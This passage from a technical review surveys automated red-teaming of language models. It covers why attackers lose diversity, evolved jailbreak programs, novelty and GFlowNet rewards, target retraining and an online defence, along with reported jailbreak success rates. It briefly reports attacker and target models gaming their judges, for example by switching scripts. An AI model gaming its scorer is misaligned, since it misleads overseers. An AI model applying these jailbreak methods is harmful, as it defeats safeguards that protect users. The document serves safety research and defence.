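More optimisation can also reduce variety. When Liu and colleagues refined STAR's strategies with a mutation algorithm, attacks succeeded more often than with either method alone, but the strategies became less diverse. The researchers suggest that feedback draws the search towards a few high-reward patterns.

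Outside jailbreaking, *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding questions that a shopping assistant answers unhelpfully. Among the four existing methods tested, those with a greater average distance between questions found fewer failures. The least diverse method had a distance of 0.36 and got unhelpful answers to 45.6% of its questions, while the most diverse, PAIR, had a distance of 0.58 and a failure rate of 31.6%. The four methods also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that variety caused the drop. The paper's own method had a distance of 0.55 and a failure rate of 56.3%, so a search can do well on both. It also used the fewest tokens per question, but the study did not give every method the same budget.

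### Evolving the attack procedure

All these searches follow a procedure that a person designed. A language model able to write code can change the procedure itself, including how the search generates prompts, what it stores and when it switches strategy.

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) starts with an archive of two existing red-teaming systems. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and programs several new systems. The one that performs best on a small set of requests joins the archive after a fuller test. The resulting systems succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 60% for Adversarial Reasoning, the method that inspired the stronger of the two starting systems.

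The new programs soon began to resemble one another. Over ten generations of the search against Llama 2, the designs used attack templates ten times, genetic operators ten times and a technique for suppressing refusals eight times. Yuan and colleagues describe this as mode collapse and attribute it to GPT-5's training on the published literature. Having a model invent whole procedures therefore shifts the repetition from individual attacks to the procedures that produce them. The search also depended on the stronger of the two original systems, without which it stopped improving after the second generation.

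In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues rewarded systems for successful prompts that were far from earlier successes in embedding space. The average distance rose steadily over the generations. Because the reward directly favored distance, this rise does not show whether the systems found new approaches or placed old ones in new settings. A tester would have to classify the strategies or read a sample of the prompts to find out.

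*RedDarwin* starts from a much broader archive of 47 published attacks, each rewritten as a program. A coding agent revises individual programs, combines pairs and writes new ones. The pairs are chosen by a form of Thompson sampling in which a program's record depends on how well its descendants performed, so a mediocre attack can still be chosen often if its descendants do well. The agent's revisions improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their average success rate on the models used for development from 18.8% to 47.3%.

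The strongest case for keeping a varied collection of attack programs is how differently they performed on a new target. One evolved program succeeded on 96.5% of requests against the development models but on only 12% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not used during evolution. Another succeeded on 78% during development and 84% on Gemini, the highest rate of all the programs tested there. A search that kept only the best performer during development would have discarded the program that worked best on Gemini.

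A small ablation supports this. It used 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with ten target calls per request in every condition. A coding agent based on Kimi K3 succeeded on 25% of requests without stored attacks, 50% with the original ones and 75% when it also had the evolved ones. The ten calls exclude those made during evolution, so the test measures how useful a finished collection is, not how efficiently it can be built. Another agent, Grok 4.6, gained less from the full collection, rising from 30% to 50%, so the benefit depended on how well the agent chose and adapted attacks.

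## Training the attacker, and training the target against it

Most of these methods leave the attacker model unchanged and control what it reads or which of its prompts are kept. A tester can also train the attacker on its results so that it writes better prompts from the first attempt, but this usually makes the prompts much more alike. Retraining the target on the attacks that succeeded can counteract this, because those attacks then stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

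### Why a trained attacker settles on one kind of prompt

Perez and colleagues introduced the standard approach in 2022. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely the more reward they earn, and took the reward from a classifier that rated the target's replies. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the objective as

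E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where R(y) is the classifier's score for the target's reply, π is the attacker and π_ref is the model it started as. Preference training has the same objective with a different reward, so here too the optimum multiplies each prompt's original probability by exp(R/β).

Suppose an attacker has three equally likely approaches, with average scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The optimal attacker uses the first approach 79% of the time at β = 0.05 and 99% of the time at β = 0.02. Using each approach in proportion to its score would give shares of 36%, 32% and 32%, and would lower the average score only from 0.90 at β = 0.02 to 0.84. The collapsed attacker is still optimal because the weak KL penalty is the only part of the objective that rewards variety.

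Raising β keeps the attacker closer to the original model, which preserves more variety. But Hong and colleagues found that this also made the attacks less effective, since the original model was not good at attacking. No value of β gave them both variety and success. They add that the objective does not reward trying anything new, so even an attacker with some randomness left may keep sending a few prompts that have already worked.

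*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the reward for variety from its method, and the attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts. Against one target, the published examples are little more than the same two words repeated.

### Measuring the collapse

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the collapse across updates. Before each update, the attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 behaviours. The target was Phi-4-mini, and the only reward was the judge's yes-or-no verdict. After every second attacker update, Tava also trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked.

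The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each prompt with the others written for the same behaviour. It weights a prompt by

A = (r − r̄)/σ

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r among the 16 prompts. If only one prompt succeeds, its weight is +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If 15 succeed, each gets +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.9. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every weight is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from that behaviour. A success earns nothing extra for being different from the other successes.

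Tava tested the attacker on 26 other behaviours with eight prompts each, and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between prompts for the same behaviour. After 24 updates, the attackers in three runs retained 61% to 63% of their original diversity. Their first-prompt success rate against the original target rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, so a tester who tracked only success would have missed the loss of diversity. By the end, at least one of the eight prompts succeeded on every behaviour.

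Part of the drop in diversity comes from prompt length, which roughly doubled in two of the runs, because longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the attackers retained 68% to 72% of their diversity. Tava also chose to stop training after seeing checkpoints that met the threshold for a clear loss, which may make the results look more certain than they are.

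The attackers lost diversity partly because they came to favour certain strategies. Across the three runs, one family of strategies grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. In one run, its share in the last three updates was only 38%, yet that attacker lost as much diversity as the others, so its prompts must also have become more alike within each family. That change would not show up in a count of strategies.

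### Where the narrowing starts

The target may cause the narrowing by learning to refuse most attacks, which leaves the attacker with only a few that work. In the follow-up *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested this by comparing a run like the earlier ones with one in which the target never changed. In a third run, the attacker learned at half the usual rate.

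| Measure | Target retrained | Target fixed | Target retrained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 99% |
| Diversity retained after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Successful prompts after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful prompts after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker's attacks became less diverse even when the target stayed the same, so a changing target cannot be the main cause. Retraining the target may have delayed the loss of diversity, but one run per condition is weak evidence for that. The first two runs already differed clearly in diversity after the second attacker update, even though their settings had been identical until then.

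Slower learning mostly delayed the loss of diversity. After 12 updates, the slow attacker had kept nearly all its diversity but had learned little. Once 40% to 50% of its prompts succeeded, it retained about 75% of its diversity, compared with 93% for the faster attacker with a retrained target and 68% for the faster attacker with a fixed target.

The narrowing seems to start with small differences in success. In every update that Tava examined from the three earlier runs, the successful prompts were more alike than the full set. In the new runs, prompts that most resembled an earlier success had a success rate 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the rest over the first 12 updates, whether or not the target changed. Each update favours these prompts, so the next batch contains more of them.

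One pattern took over the attacker's prompts with only a modest advantage in success rate. Late in the run with a retrained target, 83% to 88% of the attacker's training prompts began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for prompts with other openings.

GRPO's weights help explain why the alternatives did not recover. Once nearly all 16 prompts have the same opening, those prompts largely determine the average reward, so their weights are close to 0. The few prompts that differ succeed slightly less often and therefore get negative weights on average. Tava observed this shift but did not test whether a different reward would prevent it, so the causal explanation is plausible but unproven.

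### Paying the attacker for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward prompts for being new. Hong and colleagues add two kinds of term to the objective:

E[R(y) − λ_E·log π(x) + Σ λ_i·B_i(x)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, and the λs set the weight of each term. The term −λ_E·log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for choosing prompts less predictably. Each B_i measures novelty compared with all the prompts the attacker has written during training. One version penalises shared word sequences. The other penalises similar meaning:

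B(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

where φ(x) is the embedding of the new prompt and the sum runs over the earlier prompts x′. A successful approach therefore becomes less rewarding as the attacker repeats it.

However, a sum over the whole history is better at keeping the attacker out of crowded areas than at preventing individual repeats. After 10,000 prompts, an exact copy of one of them adds only 1 to a sum that may already be in the thousands. Measuring the distance to the few most similar earlier prompts would make the copy easier to detect.

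The experiments used a small attacker, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and three random seeds per method. On a task where the target continued a film review, novelty rewards produced more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning and about as many toxic replies. Against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, they increased both variety and toxicity. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped there because successful prompts were harder to find.

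Randomness alone was less effective. On the film reviews, the entropy bonus slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. Raising the temperature to 2.0 also helped, but much less than the novelty terms.

The same method found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier rated as toxic from Llama 2 7B, which had produced none in its developers' own test. That count may include classifier errors. In one published example, the model denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gives the reply a 51% chance of being toxic. In another, which scored 94%, the model tells the user that they cannot become a doctor because they are a language model. Both replies are confused but hardly toxic. Rewarding an attacker for novelty leads it to explore the classifier's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses.

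The weights also need tuning. If novelty counts for too little, the attacker still collapses. If it counts for too much, the attacker can earn a high reward with novel prompts that do not work.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of looking for the output with the highest one. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied the idea to attackers. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the training loss for a prompt x as

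L(x) = (log π(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is 0 only when π(x) = R(x)/Z, so it penalises writing a prompt too often as well as too rarely. It can also be calculated for any prompt, whichever version of the attacker wrote it. The attacker can therefore keep learning from old successes that it no longer writes.

The word "reward" is misleading here, because R(x) is not the judge's score. It is

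R(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(s(x)/β)

where s(x) is the average score of the target's replies. Dividing this by Z gives the same optimum as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 and a β of 0.02, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would also use the first approach 99% of the time. Its advantage must come from how it learns, including its use of old prompts, or from a better choice of β.

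Choosing β is difficult because the right value depends on how many useless prompts the attacker might write, which the tester does not know in advance. Suppose the attacker also has nine useless approaches that score 0, each initially as likely as each of the three useful ones. At β = 1, the three useful approaches get similar shares of the prompts, but 57% of the prompts are useless. At β = 0.2, only 4% are useless, and the best approach takes a moderate 43%.

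*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* reports that the settings were hard to choose in practice and therefore adds a second stage. This stage collects the high-scoring prompts from GFlowNet training and trains the original model to imitate them. The collection can preserve a kind of prompt that the GFlowNet found early but later produced less often.

Even then, Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers concentrated on a few kinds of request that were easy to find. All three example prompts in their paper ask how to find out where somebody lives.

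### Assigning goals and scoring partial progress

An attacker is less able to reuse one prompt if each attempt has its own goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generates many instructions, each paired with its own scoring criteria. The attacker receives an instruction and an example attack, and the program scores the result against that instruction's criteria. A prompt that works for one goal gets no reward under another, much as a prompt in an archive competes only within its own cell. The attacker can still use the same strategy for every goal, so the method also rewards attacks that differ from past attempts.

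*AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains the attacker to invent strategies. One copy of Vicuna-7B describes a strategy, and a second copy, whose weights stay fixed, applies it to a forbidden request. Before calling the target, the program checks that the strategy differs enough from earlier ones and that the rewritten request still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the program stops the attempt and penalizes the attacker. Stopping early saves calls to the target and prevents the attacker from offsetting the penalty for a repeated strategy with a high score.

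AUTO-RT also deals with sparse rewards, which arise because a well-defended target refuses nearly everything. Liu and colleagues train a copy of the target on harmful answers to weaken its safeguards, and send each prompt to both models. The reward is 0 if the weakened copy gives a safe reply, 1 if only the copy gives a harmful one, and 2 if both do. If one prompt in 1,000 succeeds against the target and one in 20 against the copy, about 50 prompts in a batch of 1,000 earn a reward instead of one.

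If the copy is too weak, its replies reveal little about the real target. Liu and colleagues therefore make a series of progressively weaker copies and look for reversals, in which a prompt works on one copy but fails on an even weaker one. They choose the last copy before reversals become much more common.

The table shows the average success rate of the 100 best strategies found by each method.

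| Target | Strategies from examples, no training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | AUTO-RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% | 32.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.8% | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 2.1% | 11.0% |

On the two Llama models, ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than no training, probably because it received so few rewards. AUTO-RT did best on all three models. These rates are somewhat inflated for every method because Liu and colleagues chose the 100 best strategies using the same requests they report results on. AUTO-RT's strategies were usually more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, but slightly less varied on Llama 2 13B.

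Liu and colleagues then defended each target against the strategies from the first round and ran the attacks again. On Vicuna-7B, AUTO-RT's success rate fell from 56% to 47%, while the rate for an attacker trained only to imitate its own successes fell from 37% to 5%. This test is more informative than a distance between embeddings because it shows whether the attacker can still succeed after developers fix the weaknesses it found first.

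### The trade-off in Jailbreak-Zero

Success and variety may also conflict with realism. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a general safety policy instead of a specific request and measures three objectives.

- Coverage is the share of combinations of policy and language for which more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts are both successful and unique. A prompt counts as unique if it shares few word pairs with other successes.
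- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts, found by clustering their embeddings.
- Fidelity compares the prompts with those of real users. A small language model trained on user prompts measures how predictable each set is, and fidelity is the perplexity of the real prompts divided by that of the generated ones. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text.

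An attacker that relies on one strong strategy can have high coverage and low diversity. One that uses strange wording may raise coverage or diversity but lower fidelity. The diversity measure can also make one strategy applied to many topics look varied, as happens in an archive. Fidelity can exceed 1 if the prompts are more predictable than real ones, so bland text can score higher than the unusual prompts that some users write.

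The fine-tuned version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. It pairs about 2,000 of the highest-scoring prompts per policy with prompts chosen at random from the rest. To preserve diversity, it repeatedly finds the two most similar prompts in the training set and removes one, so that common strategies do not dominate. To control fidelity, it mixes two sets of next-token probabilities:

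(1 − α)·p_attack + α·p_user

where p_attack comes from the attacker and p_user from the model of real users. Raising α makes the prompts more realistic but less successful. A tester can change α without retraining and choose a high value to estimate ordinary users' risk or a low one to search for unknown weaknesses.

The simpler version of Jailbreak-Zero uses no training or feedback. An ordinary model writes 1,000 to 10,000 prompts in one batch, and the program tests them on a small stand-in for the target. It keeps only prompts that elicit a harmful reply five times out of five. This version succeeded on 78% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B and 100% against Llama 3 8B, compared with 60% and 88% for Adversarial Reasoning. With GPT-4 as the judge, it reached 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5.

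Requiring five harmful replies protects well against judge errors. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a useless prompt passes all five checks about three times in ten million. Errors on replies to the same prompt are probably not independent, so the real protection is weaker. Thousands of fresh attempts are clearly a strong baseline for any trained attacker, but the comparison involves very different budgets and does not show that feedback is useless.

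### Making old successes stop paying

The methods so far change the attacker's reward while the target stays the same, but *Active Attacks* also trains the target. It trains a GFlowNet attacker for a fixed number of steps, collects the successful prompts and trains the target to refuse them. It then resets the attacker to its original state, clears its memory of old prompts and starts again.

In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the first attacker settles on the best approach. If retraining the target cuts that approach's score to 0.1, the next attacker, at β = 0.02, would hardly use it and split its attempts equally between the other two. Successive attackers can thus cover a wide range of approaches even if each one collapses.

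The reset matters because a collapsed attacker is slow to change. After the first round, it uses the other two approaches only 1.3% of the time, so it would write about 75 prompts on average before trying either one, while a fresh attacker would try one within one or two prompts.

Yun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker against four small open models. For each attack method, they then trained each original model on the prompts that method had found, and tested it against attacks from several methods. The table shows the defence rate, which is the share of these attacks that got a safe reply, averaged over the four models.

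| Source of the training prompts | Defence rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

In a direct comparison, 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts still worked against models trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked against models trained on the Active Attacks prompts. Training on the wider collection therefore protected against the narrower one, but not the reverse. The paper's abstract calls this an improvement of more than 400 times, which is misleading because the two rates come from different attackers and different targets.

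All these attackers started from similar models and learned from a classifier's verdicts, so training a target against one may protect it from the others without protecting it from human testers or multi-turn attacks. The defence rate also does not count wrongly refused requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

### Training both sides together

Active Attacks retrains the target in separate rounds, while co-training alternates much shorter updates of the attacker and the target, so that each keeps adapting to the other. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) analyses co-training theoretically as a game and identifies the attacker's mode collapse as the key problem. If the attacker produces only a few kinds of attack, the target is trained against only those.

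*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to set up the game. Self-RedTeam trains one model in both roles by self-play, while AdvGame trains two separate models with DPO. The paper's own method, AdvGRPO, also uses two models but trains both with GRPO. It trains the attacker alone first, because otherwise the target would dominate.

AdvGRPO mixes harmful and harmless requests in each of the target's training batches so that the target doesn't learn to refuse everything. The target's reward is 1 minus the attacker's score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. AdvGRPO normalises the two rewards separately so that neither dominates.

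The attacker and the target both found ways to exploit the scoring. In long conversations, the attacker often answered the forbidden request itself instead of getting the target to answer it, so the program scores such prompts 0. It also scores the target 0 if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because switching scripts could otherwise confuse the judge.

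Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the co-trained targets were competitive with earlier methods on safety and kept their general abilities. They tested the targets on attacks not used in training and on harmless requests that look harmful, which test for wrongful refusals. But GRPO reduced the variety of the attacker's attacks, and two recent techniques for preventing such collapse did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this loss of variety may leave the target weak against unfamiliar attacks.

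Tava's runs suggest that co-training may not protect the target even against the attacker it trains with. Late in training, 57% to 65% of the attacks succeeded against the retrained target, compared with 51% to 67% against the fixed one. The retraining had still worked by the usual measure, since on the last 20 pairs of each late update, the retrained target always favoured the preferred reply more strongly than the original model had. The attacker adapted as fast as the target learned to handle the attacks in its training set.

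One reason may be that each update to the target ran for only about 12 optimisation steps. Longer training might have stopped the attacks. The high defence rates in *Active Attacks* suggest this, but those tests used stored prompts rather than an attacker that could adapt.

Training made the targets only slightly more likely to refuse harmless prompts. In the three original runs, they refused at most two more of 56 such prompts than before (3.6 percentage points). Tava had included harmless requests in the training to prevent over-refusal. However, the test prompts were ordinary instructions, not harmless requests that sound dangerous, and 56 prompts are too few to measure a small increase precisely. A small increase in refusals is also less impressive when the target did not become much harder to attack.

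### A defence that learns during the attack

Retraining a large model after every few attacks is expensive and can damage its other abilities. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) leave the target unchanged and train a small model that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the target.

The rewriter first learns to recover the plain request from a disguised one, since the target is more likely to refuse a harmful request it can recognise. Reinforcement learning then rewards rewrites that lead to good answers for harmless requests and refusals for harmful ones. After deployment, the system treats any prompt the target refuses as harmful and updates the rewriter after every five prompts to make similar refusals more reliable. The updates also include training on stored harmless and harmful examples so that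 the rewriter does not forget how to handle either.

This turns an attacker's repetition against it. An attacker that keeps sending small variations of a refused prompt is supplying training examples for the defence. But near-copies also push the rewriter in the same direction again and again, which could make it overreact. Kaneko and colleagues therefore keep a running average v of past gradients and split each new gradient g into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it. The update uses

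g′ = λ·g_parallel + g_perpendicular

with λ set to 0.01. If v points along the first axis and the new gradient is (3, 1), the update becomes (0.03, 1). The familiar part nearly vanishes and the new part remains. GuardVal's monitor tracks only the size of a change, but this method uses real gradients and can tell whether an update repeats an earlier one.

The table gives PAIR's success rate as measured by Llama Guard. GPT-4 attacked the defended system directly, using up to 20 rounds.

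| Target | No defence | Best earlier rewriting defence | New rewriter, no online updates | New rewriter, online updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 56% | 43% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 63% | 58% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 66% | 61% | 31% |

Online updates alone cut the attack success rate by 13 to 30 percentage points. On Llama 3, removing the damping of repeated gradients raised the attack success rate by 10.9 points, more than removing any other component tested. The updates continued across the whole test set, so attacks on earlier requests may also have helped the rewriter resist attacks on later ones.

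A stall is also harder to detect when the target learns. The success rate can fall in later rounds because the defence has improved, even if the attacker's prompts are as good as ever. Fresh attempts are no longer independent either, because each one may change the target for the next. A fair comparison would require resetting the defence before every run.

To assess normal use, Kaneko and colleagues measured the target's perplexity on good human answers to harmless questions, where lower is better. With the updating rewriter, perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o-mini, from 7.2 to 6.3 on OLMo 2 and from 7.4 to 7.0 on Llama 3. Without online updates, it was another 0.2 lower on each model, so learning during the attack made normal use slightly worse.

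But perplexity does not measure wrongful refusals, the most likely side effect of this design. The system detects refusals using a list of 208 phrases and treats every refused prompt as harmful. If the target wrongly refuses a harmless question, the rewriter learns to make that refusal more likely. Practice on stored harmless prompts should limit the damage, but measuring by how much would require counting refused harmless requests before and after a long attack.
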